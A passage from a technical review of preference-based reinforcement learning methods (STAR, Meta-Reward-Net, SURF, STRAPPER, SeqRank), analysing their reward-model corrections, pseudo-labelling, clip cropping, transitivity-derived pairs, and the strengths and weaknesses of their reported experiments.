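The idea is easiest to see with discrete actions, as in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where the program stores the buffer as a graph of states joined by the actions taken between them. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest value among all actions in the next state, while the conservative version considers only actions the agent has tried there. Suppose the agent has tried two actions, valued at 5 and 6, and the network estimates 9 for an untried one. With a current reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 9 ≈ 9.4, and the conservative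 one is 0.5 + 0.99 × 6 ≈ 6.4.

Bai and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the conservative Q-values converge to values no higher than the optimal ones, and equal to them if the agent has tried every action in every state. The main step in the proof is that the highest value among some of the actions can't exceed the highest value among all of them.

STAR also needs the smoothing because the theorem assumes the same reward on both sides and so doesn't protect against a wrong reward. If Cheetah has often raised its leg and the reward model overrates that, the conservative Q-function overrates it too. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes this weakness for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Overestimated rewards lead such an agent to combine parts of different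 recordings too optimistically, which undermines the caution built into its value estimates.

With continuous actions, the program can't list the tried actions in each state, so STAR replaces the maximum with a softer average over actions a in the buffer:

V(s) = β ln E[ exp(Q_c(s, a) / β) ]

Here Q_c is the conservative Q-function. A β near zero gives the maximum value among the tried actions, and a very large β gives their average. For three tried actions worth 10, 20 and 30, STAR's setting of β = 6 gives 24.6, between the average of 20 and the maximum of 30. A continuous state rarely recurs exactly, so the buffer usually holds only one action for it. The calculation then depends on the network generalizing from similar states, and the theorem no longer applies.

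The conservative Q-function doesn't choose actions itself. It defines a reference policy that takes each action with a probability proportional to exp Q_c(s, a). The agent's own policy π then maximises

Q(s, π(s)) − η · KL(π ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and η weights that distance. TD3's policy outputs a single action, so the divergence is only defined if the program adds random spread around it. With a fixed spread, everything in the KL term is constant except the average of Q_c, so the policy maximises Q + η Q_c.

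STAR adds the conservative estimate Q_c to the ordinary estimate Q with a weight η of 0.1. For example, an untried action with Q = 9.0 and Q_c = 4.0 totals 9.40, while a familiar one with Q = 8.7 and Q_c = 8.5 totals 9.55, so the agent chooses the familiar action. If Q overrated the untried action at 10, the agent would choose it despite its low Q_c. The conservative term can therefore change the choice between actions with similar Q values, but it still lets the agent try an action that looks much better, which the agent needs to do to learn anything new. The 2024 preprint lists a weight of 6, which would make the conservative estimate dominate.

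The formulas and pseudocode in the STAR paper probably contain misprints, so the formulas above follow the paper's explanations instead. The printed average has 1/β in front of the exponential, where it doesn't produce the stated limits. The KL term has a plus sign, which would encourage the policy to move away from the reference. The pseudocode for continuous actions refers to the hard-label loss and to a policy objective without the KL term, so anyone who implemented it literally would get neither correction.

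### Meta-Reward-Net: checking the reward through the Q-function

Three years earlier, Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), had looked for a way to use the Q-function to improve the reward model. PEBBLE trains its reward model only to rank the labelled clips correctly. Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) also tests whether the Q-function that results from those rewards ranks them correctly. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the Q-values of each clip's first state and action, written here as Q(A₁) and Q(B₁):

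P(A ≻ B) = exp Q(A₁) / (exp Q(A₁) + exp Q(B₁))

Each correction has four steps:

1. The program copies the Q-function and trains the copy for one step on transitions from the replay buffer, with the current predicted rewards.
2. It measures how well the copy predicts the teacher's labels.
3. It calculates, by differentiating through the training step, how a change in each predicted reward would have affected those predictions. It adjusts the reward model accordingly.
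4. It trains the real Q-function and the policy with the adjusted rewards.

For a single transition, the third step effectively raises the reward if a higher Q-value there would improve the predictions, and lowers it if a higher Q-value would worsen them. A label can therefore affect the rewards of transitions that no clip contained, which the ordinary loss does only through generalisation. MRN makes this correction once every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task, and also keeps the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

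The formula uses the Q-value as a measure of how good the clip was, which is only roughly right. The teacher judged 50 recorded steps, whereas the Q-value estimates the return if the current policy took over after the first action. Suppose an early Walker starts well and then falls, and the teacher rejects the clip. A later policy might handle the same start without falling. A high Q-value would then be correct, but MRN would count it as an error and adjust the rewards in the wrong direction. MRN is safest when the clips come from a policy close to the current one.

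Liu and colleagues compared MRN with PEBBLE on nine tasks, with 100 to 10,000 labels and ten runs each. Both methods used soft actor-critic. MRN did clearly better with few labels. When the team raised the budget on Walker and on a door-opening task from 100 to 2,000 labels, its advantage shrank, as we would expect if MRN mainly compensates for a shortage of labels.

The evidence that MRN learns a more accurate Q-function than PEBBLE is weaker. On the door task, the mean squared error of the Q-values was 0.48 with MRN, 0.52 with PEBBLE and 0.45 with the true reward. On Walker, the errors were 0.10, 0.12 and 0.07, respectively. The differences between MRN and PEBBLE are no larger than the standard deviations across runs.

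### STAR's results with 100 to 4,000 labels

Bai and colleagues tested STAR against PEBBLE and MRN on six tasks with continuous actions. They gave each method 100 labels for Cheetah, button pressing and window opening, 200 for Walker, 1,000 for Quadruped and 4,000 for sweeping. A scripted teacher provided the labels without errors. All methods used PEBBLE's initial exploration and disagreement sampling, and each result is an average over five runs. The scores below are fractions of what soft actor-critic achieved with the true reward.

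| Tasks | PEBBLE | MRN | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, Walker, Quadruped | 0.704 | 0.781 | 0.881 |
| Button, window, sweeping | 0.358 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.531 | 0.698 | 0.941 |

STAR's average is 34.8% higher than MRN's, and SURF, a method that adds labels guessed by the reward model, reached only 0.430. On Walker, STAR stayed ahead with budgets of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 labels. But the shaded bands around the learning curves are 78% confidence intervals. The more usual 95% intervals would be at least one and a half times as wide, which matters for comparisons on single tasks with only five runs.

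The score of 1.000 on the robot arm doesn't mean that the arm always succeeded. In the ablation, which retrained STAR without some of its parts, the complete method opened the window in 65% of attempts and swept the object into the hole in 81.2%. Either soft actor-critic also failed fairly often with the true reward, or the two sets of numbers come from different runs or stages of training. In both cases, the success rates give a better idea of what the robot can do.

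### Whether TD3 accounts for part of the gain

Besides its two corrections, STAR builds its policy learning on TD3, while the original versions of PEBBLE and MRN use soft actor-critic. TD3 learns a policy that outputs one action per state, adds noise for exploration, and updates the policy less often than the Q-functions. Unlike soft actor-critic, it has no bonus for varied actions.

Bai and colleagues write that all methods shared the same network architecture and hyperparameters and differed only in method-specific parts such as the loss. They also report using the public code for PEBBLE and MRN, which contains soft actor-critic. They don't mention converting this code to TD3, and they list settings only for soft actor-critic. STAR therefore most likely ran on TD3 and the other methods on soft actor-critic.

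The online comparison also has no TD3 agent trained on the true reward. STAR's scores are fractions of what soft actor-critic achieved, so they would be too high if TD3 learns some of these tasks better than soft actor-critic does. Part of the rise from 0.531 to 0.941 may therefore come from TD3 rather than from better use of labels. Running PEBBLE on TD3 would show how much.

This problem doesn't affect the ablation if all its versions use TD3, which seems likely. The Cheetah figures are returns, and the others are success rates.

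| Task (labels) | Neither correction | Smoothing only | Conservative Q only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (100) | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Window (100) | 10.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Sweeping (4,000) | 41.6% | 51.4% | 59.7% | 81.2% |

Each correction helps on all three tasks, and together they raise Cheetah's return by 45%. These results are better evidence for STAR than the comparison with PEBBLE. The conservative Q-function helps somewhat more than smoothing on every task. Since it can't correct a wrong reward, overestimation from bootstrapping must be a large part of the problem.

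The overfitting explanation fits the sweeping task less well. With 4,000 labels, the reward model should overfit much less than with 100, yet removing smoothing from the complete method lowers performance by 21.5 percentage points, compared with 15 on the window task. The sweeping task is harder, and 4,000 labels may still be too few. Testing one task at several label budgets, with and without smoothing, would show whether smoothing helps less as labels accumulate.

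Bai and colleagues also measured overestimation. On Cheetah, they averaged the Q-function's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the discounted true reward the policy then collected. The estimates were 25% too high for MRN and 7% too high for STAR. They credit the KL term for the smaller error, but the comparison mixes two reward scales. The Q-function learned from predicted rewards between −1 and 1 with an arbitrary zero, whereas the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Smoothing also makes the predicted rewards smaller, which could lower the estimates without making them more accurate. It would have been better to compare the estimates with the sum of predicted rewards along the same episodes, because any remaining difference would come from the Q-function alone.

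### Tests with human labels

Bai and colleagues also tested STAR *offline*, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything itself. People with experience of robot tasks provided 100 to 1,000 labels per task. The team reports an improvement of 29.7% over the state of the art. That figure matches STAR's lead over IPL, a method that derives the reward from the Q-function, averaged over three groups of tasks (mazes, locomotion and a robot arm). On the same average, STAR's lead over the method of Tu and colleagues is only about 4%. On the robot arm, IPL did slightly better than STAR, with 79.3% against 77.0%.

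The team also trained four new behaviours online with 50 human labels each, including a crouching march for Walker and a backflip for Hopper. Lee and colleagues had already taught Hopper a backflip with plain PEBBLE, also using 50 labels. The STAR demonstrations include no success rates and no PEBBLE agent trained on the same labels, so they can't show whether STAR's corrections save a human teacher any work.

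## SURF: labels guessed by the reward model, and shortened clips

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) tries to make the reward model more confident about pairs the teacher has never seen, whereas STAR, published three years later, responds to scarce labels by making the model less confident about pairs the teacher has compared. PEBBLE's reward model learns only from the clips in the queries, although the replay buffer holds far more behaviour that nobody has judged. In SURF, the reward model also predicts the teacher's answer for random pairs from the buffer and trains on its most confident predictions. SURF also shortens the clips at random, so that one label applies to many slightly different pairs. The rest of the method, from exploration to soft actor-critic, is the same as in PEBBLE.

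### Training on guessed labels

A guess of this kind is a *pseudo-label*. The technique comes from image classification, where labelled pictures are also scarcer than unlabelled ones. Each training step of the reward model has four parts:

1. The program draws a batch of labelled pairs and μ times as many unlabelled pairs.
2. The reward model predicts which clip of each unlabelled pair the teacher would prefer. If it gives that clip a probability above a threshold τ, the prediction becomes the pair's pseudo-label. Otherwise the program skips the pair.
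3. The program shortens both clips in every remaining pair.
4. The optimiser adjusts the reward model to lower the combined loss.

With ℓ for the Bradley–Terry loss on one pair, the combined loss is

loss = ℓ(labelled pair, teacher's label) + λ · 1[P > τ] · ℓ(unlabelled pair, pseudo-label)

averaged over the batches. The factor 1[P > τ] is 1 if the pair passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the weight of the guesses. Park and colleagues used λ = 1 and μ = 4 on all tasks where the agent receives positions and velocities. They set τ to 0.999 for Cheetah, window opening and sweeping, and to 0.99 for the other tasks.

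The program collected 100 unlabelled pairs per labelled pair for budgets under 1,000 labels, and ten for larger budgets. A run with 400 labels therefore had 40,000 unlabelled pairs. The program drew these at random but chose the teacher's queries by disagreement sampling. It recomputed the pseudo-labels at every training step, so a guess could change, or its confidence could fall below the threshold, when new labels arrived.

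### What the threshold lets through

Let Δ again be the gap between the two summed rewards, here the favoured clip's sum minus the other's. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair passes the threshold only if

Δ > ln(τ / (1 − τ))

For τ = 0.99, a pair gets a guessed label only if the gap between the two clips' total predicted rewards exceeds ln 99, or about 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − P, which is then below 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a pair with equal predicted rewards.

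| Threshold τ | Smallest gap | Average difference per step (60-step clips) | Largest push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

The test is fairly easy to pass, as the third column shows, although the first column makes it look strict. Predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a difference of 0.08 per step is only 4% of the range, but added up over 60 steps it makes the predicted preference nearly certain.

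As the last column shows, the model's predictions for such pairs are already close to their pseudo-labels, so each pair produces only a small gradient. Park and colleagues describe the effect of training on them as *entropy minimisation*, because it makes the model's predictions on unlabelled pairs more decisive. Small gradients can still matter, because the few labelled pairs also produce small gradients once the model fits them, and the optimiser, Adam, scales its steps to the recent size of the gradients. However, if the loss used exactly the clips that produced the guess, each pseudo-label would mostly confirm what the model already predicts.

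This also makes SURF hard to combine with STAR. Label smoothing with ε = 0.05 trains the model towards a gap of 2.9 on labelled pairs, well below the 4.6 that SURF's threshold requires, so few unlabelled pairs would probably pass it.

### Cropping the clips

*Temporal cropping* helps the reward model learn more from the pseudo-labels. The program takes two 60-step clips, picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps, and cuts a segment of that length from each clip at a separate random starting point. The cropped pair keeps the original label. Both crops must be the same length because the model compares their total rewards. If one crop had 55 steps and the other 45, adding 0.5 to the reward at every step would give the longer crop a 5-point advantage.

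For an unlabelled pair, SURF guesses the label from the full clips and computes the loss on the crops. Suppose the full gap is 5.0, which gives a probability of 0.993 and passes the threshold of 0.99. If the difference is spread evenly over the clips, a 45-step crop keeps a gap of 3.75, and the push on it is 0.023 instead of 0.007. If most of the difference lies in the steps that were cut, the remaining gap might be 1.2 and the push 0.23, about 35 times as strong as on the full pair. This trains the model to predict a larger difference between the clips from the steps that remain.

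Cropping helps with the teacher's labels in a similar way. A network might fit a label by giving a very high reward to one odd posture at the end of the winning clip. That reward can't explain the label in crops without the posture, so the loss pushes the network towards features that last throughout the clip. With these lengths and starting points, each label yields 1,441 different pairs of crops, but they overlap heavily and so contain far less information than 1,441 labels would.

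The crops can also include steps that the teacher never judged. According to *PbRL*, a cnblogs blog post with a reader's notes on the paper's open review, the teacher compares 50-step clips, and the program stores five extra steps on either side. This would explain why Park and colleagues list a segment length of 50 but a length of 60 before cropping.

### Confident mistakes

A pseudo-label can only extend what the reward model has already learned, including its errors, because it contains no new information about what the teacher wants. Suppose the reward model for a drawer-opening task has learned to reward a low gripper, an accidental feature of the labelled clips, like Cheetah's raised leg. In an unlabelled pair, one clip shows the arm pulling the drawer open from above, and the other shows it pressing on the table. If the model gives the second clip 0.08 more reward per step, the total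 gap is 4.8, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the second clip is 0.992. The pair passes the threshold, and the reward model is trained on the wrong label as it would be on any other.

The threshold can't catch this mistake because the same faulty reward produces both the guess and the confidence. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a method for learning from fixed recordings, adds a second filter that accepts only pairs on which an ensemble of reward models gives similar predictions. This removes guesses that depend on the random starting weights of one network. The filter doesn't help with the drawer if all the networks have learned the same shortcut from the same labels.

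Wrong guesses may also lead to more wrong guesses. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that when language models trained on their own majority answers, the pseudo-labels became steadily less accurate before training collapsed, and that masking the wrong ones kept training stable. SURF is better protected because every training step also includes answers from the teacher, but this protection is weak when there are very few of them.

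Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested SURF on agents that learned offline, with only ten labels per task. Compared with training on the ten labels alone, SURF raised the average success rate on four robot-arm tasks from 31.0% to 51.0%, but it lowered the normalised score from 36.5 to 9.3 on one set of Hopper recordings and from 89.1 to 65.5 on a second. Luu and colleagues suspect that inaccurate pseudo-labels caused the drop, and their experiments support this. When a scripted teacher labelled the additional pairs, the agent scored 101.9 on the second Hopper set and succeeded in 80.1% of attempts on the robot-arm tasks. The additional pairs were therefore useful, and much of the loss probably came from the labels SURF gave them.

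Park and colleagues don't report how often SURF guesses wrong, though this would be easy to measure in a simulation. The scripted teacher can answer every unlabelled pair, so a researcher could count the wrong guesses among the labels that pass the threshold and see how the count changes with the budget.

### Crops that lose the deciding moment

Cropping assumes that the teacher would give the same answer for the shortened clips. This is reasonable for walking, where one second looks much like the next, but riskier for tasks where a short event decides the comparison.

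Suppose the first clip in a drawer-opening query shows the arm hovering for 42 steps at a true reward of 1 per step, then pulling the drawer open for eight steps at 9 per step. In the second clip, the arm touches the handle throughout and earns 2 per step. The totals are 114 and 100, so a scripted teacher prefers the first clip. SURF then takes a 45-step crop from each clip. The first crop starts five steps before the judged part of its clip and stops ten steps before the end, so it leaves out the drawer opening. If the five extra steps also show hovering, the first crop totals 45 and the second totals 90, but the label still favours the first. Training on this label pushes the reward model to score hovering above touching the handle.

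Such reversals can be common. If the arm in this example keeps earning 9 per step once the drawer is open, about 29% of the random crops reverse the order. The label is still correct for the other crops, so the reward model receives a weaker and noisier version of it. Cropping never removes events near the middle, because every crop of a 60-step clip contains steps 16 to 45.

Park and colleagues tested cropping on Walker with 100 labels, letting the clip length deviate by up to 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. All four settings improved on PEBBLE, though 20 did slightly worse than 10. Walking has few deciding moments, so this is weak evidence about tasks like the drawer. Adding cropping to PEBBLE also helped with opening a window and hammering, which suggests that the benefit can outweigh the damaged labels on manipulation tasks too.

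SURF compared cropping with two ways of altering the states. Multiplying each state by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped on Walker, but less than cropping did. Adding random noise made the results worse. Combining either one with cropping brought no further gain.

### Results on robots and robot arms

Park and colleagues tested SURF with an error-free scripted teacher and averaged every curve over five runs. The comparison with PEBBLE is better controlled than STAR's, because SURF's public code (alinlab's *SURF*, 2022) extends PEBBLE's, and both methods used soft actor-critic, the same settings and the same number of labels. SURF outperformed PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks and matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on four of them. It also outperformed PEBBLE on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, with 100 or 1,000 labels depending on the task.

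The best-known result is for opening a window. With 400 labels, SURF performed as well as soft actor-critic with the true reward, while PEBBLE fell far behind. Park and colleagues also write that PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels for this, about six times as many. That number comes from the original PEBBLE experiments, which differed in several ways:

| | PEBBLE, original experiment | SURF |
|---|---|---|
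| Labels for window opening | 2,500 | 400 |
| Steps per clip shown to the teacher | 10 | 50 |
| Total steps shown | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Queries per session | 64 every 2,400 steps | 10 every 5,000 steps |
| Choice of queries | entropy | disagreement |
| Runs | 10 | 5 |

SURF used 84% fewer labels, but the teacher saw only 20% fewer steps. The workload for a person watching the clips would fall by somewhere between these figures. Lee and colleagues tried no budget smaller than 2,500 labels on this task, so PEBBLE may have needed fewer. The run in which both methods had 400 labels and 50-step clips is much better evidence that SURF's additions help.

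Park and colleagues repeated the comparison on Walker with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels. SURF did better with every number of labels, and its advantage was largest with 50 and 100. Extra training pairs have the most to add when labels are scarce, but the reward model's guesses should also be least reliable then. On a task as regular as walking, even a rough reward model may rank most random pairs correctly, because many of them compare a fall with a few steps forward. The drop on Hopper in the offline experiments shows that this isn't guaranteed.

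The team also tested pseudo-labels and cropping separately, on Walker with 100 labels, window opening with 400 and hammering with 10,000. Each improved PEBBLE on its own, and using both worked best on all three tasks. Pseudo-labels therefore help even when the reward model trains on the same uncropped clips it labeled. The gain on hammering is harder to attribute to a shortage of labels, although 10,000 may still be too few for a hard task.

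The settings needed little tuning on Walker. Performance fell slightly at μ = 7, perhaps because the reward model overfitted the unlabelled pairs. Performance was stable for thresholds of 0.97 and above but worse at 0.95, a usual value in image classification. Park and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold suits a choice between only two answers. The weight λ mattered most, and they left it at 1 although tuning it could have improved the results.

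The SURF paper also tests agents that receive only camera images of 84 by 84 pixels, combining PEBBLE and SURF with DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns from images. SURF again did better than PEBBLE, and with 200 labels on Walker it came close to DrQ-v2 trained on the true reward. But these runs used gentler settings. Each batch had only as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones, and on Walker and Quadruped, SURF gave pseudo-labels a weight of 0.1 and cropped 54-step clips to between 48 and 52 steps. SURF will therefore probably need tuning again when it is applied to images.

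All these results come from the team that designed the method, and later re-runs by others are less favourable.

### The similarity trap

SURF's cropping is a form of *consistency regularisation*, which trains a model to give the same answer for an example and a slightly altered copy. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) questions this principle, arguing that two almost identical clips can deserve opposite labels, which it calls the *similarity trap*. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites *STRAPPER* in its review of methods that use unlabelled pairs.

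Their example is a self-driving car. In one clip, the car drives smoothly in a straight line. A second clip is the same except for one step, in which the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. A third shows a car that weaves but endangers nobody. People prefer the first clip to the third, and the third to the second. A model that learns to ignore small differences may overlook the one step that matters. Ignoring small differences is safer in image classification, where they rarely turn one kind of object into another.

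The same problem affects pseudo-labels. When a half-trained reward model compares the smooth drive with the nearly identical one that kills a pedestrian, it may rate them about equal. Another model trained on that guess would also learn to ignore the pedestrian. SURF would discard the pair because the reward model's confidence is too low. This prevents the error, but it also means that nothing is learned from the pair.

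STRAPPER uses a form of *self-training*. One reward model trains on the teacher's labels and predicts a probability for each unlabelled pair. A new model then trains on both the labels and the predictions, replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. To counter the trap, Kang and colleagues add *peer regularisation*, which subtracts the loss that the model would have on a pair if it received the label of another, randomly chosen pair:

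loss = ℓ(pair 1, label 1) − ℓ(pair 1, label 2)

The second label says nothing about the first pair, so the model gains by disagreeing with it. The effect is easiest to see if the first clip wins as often as the second across the whole dataset. The subtracted loss then averages ½ ln(1 + exp(−Δ)) + ½ ln(1 + exp Δ), which equals ln(1 + exp(−Δ)) + Δ/2. For a pair with a hard label, the ordinary loss cancels the first part and leaves

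loss = −Δ/2

The loss now falls by the same amount for every unit of gap, however certain the model already is. For a pair with a predicted probability q, the loss is −(q − ½)Δ. A guess of 0.6 therefore also pushes the model towards complete certainty, though only a fifth as strongly as a hard label. Kang and colleagues likewise cite a theorem that the lowest loss requires giving one of the two answers a probability of zero. In practice, only the limits on the predicted rewards stop the gap from growing.

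They tested this with a scripted teacher and three runs per task. Three methods with consistency regularisation multiplied the states by random factors between 0.995 and 1.005. These methods matched or beat plain pseudo-labels on Walker and Quadruped, but did poorly on robot-arm tasks such as opening a window and pressing a button. STRAPPER, which adds peer regularisation, did as well as or better than PEBBLE and SURF on the robot-arm tasks, but the extra term lowered performance on Walker and Quadruped.

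Kang and colleagues explain that small errors more often cause failure when a robot handles objects. This is plausible, since a factor of 1.005 moves a coordinate of 0.6 metres by 3 millimetres, which could be enough to make the gripper miss. But they didn't count how often similar pairs had opposite labels, and three runs is a small sample. They could have tested the explanation by having the scripted teacher label each altered pair and checking whether the labels changed more often on the arm than on Walker.

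Peer regularisation has the opposite effect to STAR's label smoothing. Smoothing adds ε to the loss for each unit of gap between the two clips' predicted rewards, whereas peer regularisation subtracts half a point. Both teams report better results on the window-opening task, so a more or less confident reward model can't by itself explain both gains. The experiments differ in too many other ways to identify the cause, since STAR used no pseudo-labels and most likely a different learning algorithm. Testing each term separately in the same version of PEBBLE, with and without pseudo-labels, would show whether pseudo-labels change how confident a reward model should be.

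## SeqRank: extra pairs inferred from earlier answers

SURF gets its extra training pairs from the reward model's predictions, which can be wrong even when the model's confidence is high. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeqRank, which infers extra pairs from the teacher's answers instead. If the teacher prefers A to B and B to C, SeqRank adds the *derived pair* "A over C" to the training data without asking the teacher. This relies on *transitivity*, the assumption that a teacher with those two preferences also prefers A to C.

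Independent random pairs almost never allow such an inference, because they have no segments in common. SeqRank therefore reuses a segment from the previous query in each new one.

### Comparing with the previous segment or with the best

In each feedback session, the program draws new segments at random from the replay buffer, one at a time, and the teacher compares each with a segment that has already appeared. Hwang and colleagues propose two rules for choosing the old segment: *sequential comparison* uses the most recent one, and *root comparison* uses the best one so far. Under root comparison, a new segment that wins becomes the best.

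The name "root" comes from the tree in which the program stores the answers. A winning segment becomes the new root of the whole tree, and a losing segment goes directly below the current root. Each segment then beats everything on the branches below it.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate both rules with ten segments whose true rewards are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10, in that order. In the table, each segment is labeled by its reward, and the new pairs include the pair the teacher judges.

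| New segment | Sequential: compared with | New pairs | Root: compared with | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | | 15 | | 26 |

Sequential comparison yields derived pairs only while the rewards keep rising or keep falling. If four successive segments have rewards of 8, 6, 4 and 3, three labels give six pairs. If the next segment has a reward of 7, the run ends, because 7 and 4 are both better than 3 and the labels don't show which of the two is better.

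With root comparison, a losing segment adds only the pair the teacher judged. A winning segment beats the old best and therefore everything the old best had beaten, directly or indirectly. When 9 beats 8, the program adds eight pairs, and when 10 beats 9, it adds nine. In total, the nine labels give 26 pairs, 17 of them derived. Nine independent queries would give nine pairs and use 18 segments instead of ten.

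One formula in the paper defines the best segment as the one with the highest predicted reward, but the text and the example define it by the teacher's answers. The best segment can differ between the two definitions when the reward model doesn't fit every label, and the pair counts are correct only for the definition based on the teacher's answers.

### How many pairs each label yields

Hwang and colleagues call the number of pairs per label "feedback efficiency", although this doesn't measure how well the agent performs. They calculate the average ratio for segments that arrive in random order.

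For root comparison, the average is easy to derive. The k-th segment is the best so far with probability 1/k, and then it adds k − 1 pairs. Otherwise it adds one. The expected number of new pairs is

(1/k)(k − 1) + (1 − 1/k) · 1 = 2(1 − 1/k)

Summing this from the second segment to the last of M segments gives

expected pairs = 2(M − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M))

For M = 10, this is about 14.1 pairs, or 1.57 per label. The example with 26 pairs is unusually favourable because its two best segments come last and supply 17 of the pairs. If the best segment came first, every later one would lose to it and root comparison would yield no derived pairs.

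For sequential comparison, Hwang and colleagues obtain a limit of 1/(e − 2), or about 1.39 pairs per label, but the correct limit is 2(e − 2), or about 1.44. A run of L segments is in rising or falling order with probability 2/L!, and summing this over all lengths L ≥ 2 gives 2(e − 2). The paper's recurrence is exact for three segments but gives an average of 3.72 pairs for four, where the correct average is 3.75.

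| Labels in a session | Sequential, paper's formula | Sequential, direct count | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 9 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| 50 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 1.92 |
| Limit | 1.39 | 1.44 | 2 |

The sequence restarts each session, so the number of pairs per label depends more on session size than on the label budget. Park and colleagues tested SURF on window opening in sessions of ten queries. At that size, root comparison would yield 1.6 pairs per label, regardless of the number of sessions.

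Hwang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds with high probability over many sessions, but it is only 0.70 pairs per label for sequential comparison and 1 for root comparison. Both methods always yield at least 1, because each label supplies its own pair. The theory assumes that the teacher never declares a tie, and the ratio can exceed the theoretical average when ties are allowed. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured about 2.2 when they re-ran the sequential version with a teacher who could declare ties.

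### More pairs without more information

A derived pair adds no information to the labels it was inferred from. The reward model scores each segment by its summed reward, S, so if S(A) > S(B) and S(B) > S(C), then S(A) > S(C). Any reward function that fits the labels also fits the derived pairs, so these pairs can't help the reward model separate speed from an accidental feature such as Cheetah's raised leg.

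The derived pairs do change the weights in the loss. Suppose the model puts A ahead of B by 2 and B ahead of C by 2. It gives each label a probability of 0.88, so the loss pushes each gap wider with a strength of 0.12. The gap between A and C is 4, so the derived pair adds a push of only 0.02 to each of the smaller gaps. At the start of training, when all three sums are equal, every pair pushes with a strength of 0.5, and the derived pair doubles the push on each gap. It therefore works much like a higher learning rate that fades as the model fits the labels.

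The extra weight is spread unevenly. In the root example, the segments worth 8, 9 and 10 each appear in nine of the 26 pairs, while those worth 3, 4, 6 and 7 each appear in three. This may help, because the agent will try to repeat the best behaviour and errors in judging it do the most damage. It may also do harm if the network fits a few frequent segments better but the rest worse.

The number of pairs can rise while the information falls. If nothing is known about the segments beforehand, the tenth segment in root comparison has only a 10% chance of beating the best of the previous nine, so the teacher's answer is fairly predictable and carries 0.47 bits. The nine root labels carry 6.2 bits in total, compared with 9 bits for nine independent pairs. A program could also sort the segments by predicted reward and show the worst first. If the predictions were right, every new segment would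 win, and nine labels would yield the maximum of 45 pairs, all of which the reward model had already predicted.

Hwang and colleagues argue that more pairs make the reward model fit its training data faster. In their analysis, the training error shrinks in proportion to the number of optimiser steps, which is the number of pairs divided by the batch size. But the optimiser could also take more steps by going over the original labels again, which requires no new labels either.

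### The trade-off between more pairs and dependent pairs

A second part of their theory deals with *generalisation*, or how well a reward model that fits the training pairs ranks other pairs. Standard results assume independent training examples. Derived pairs aren't independent, because A over C follows from A over B and B over C. Let S be the number of pairs after T sessions and Δ the largest number of other pairs on which any one pair depends. With high probability,

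error on all pairs ≤ error on training pairs + C · √((Δ + 1) / S)

where "error" means the average loss and C depends on the number of segments per session, the size of the rewards and the required certainty.

Derived pairs raise S, which tightens the bound, but they also raise Δ, which loosens it. In a session with ten segments and nine labels, root comparison yields 14.1 pairs on average and Δ can be as high as about 17, so the fraction under the root can reach about 18/14.1 = 1.27 for one session. For nine independent pairs, Δ is 0 and the fraction is 1/9 = 0.11. The square root is therefore up to about 3.4 times larger for root comparison. C partly offsets this, because it grows with the number of segments and independent pairs use nearly twice as many.

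As the number of sessions grows, the bounds for independent pairs and root comparison both shrink as √(ln T / T). The bound for sequential comparison shrinks more slowly, as √((ln T)² / T), because Hwang and colleagues allow for longer runs as the number of sessions increases. But they also assume a fixed number of segments per session, which limits how long a run can be. The slower rate probably results from a loose estimate of Δ, so it isn't good evidence against sequential comparison.

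The theory thus gives no reason to expect root comparison to generalise better than independent pairs, because its bound shrinks at the same rate at best. Hwang and colleagues consider fast fitting more important than this worst case and rely on experiments to support this view. Similarly, *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) points out that earlier guarantees for methods that use ranking feedback don't improve with longer rankings, and can even get worse, although a longer ranking contains more information.

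### Results on eleven simulated tasks

The main experiments add SeqRank to Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), the extension of PEBBLE that also uses the Q-function to correct the reward model, so the headline gains are improvements over MRN. Hwang and colleagues ran every method ten times with an error-free scripted teacher. They also tested SeqRank on plain PEBBLE and reported those results in the supplement.

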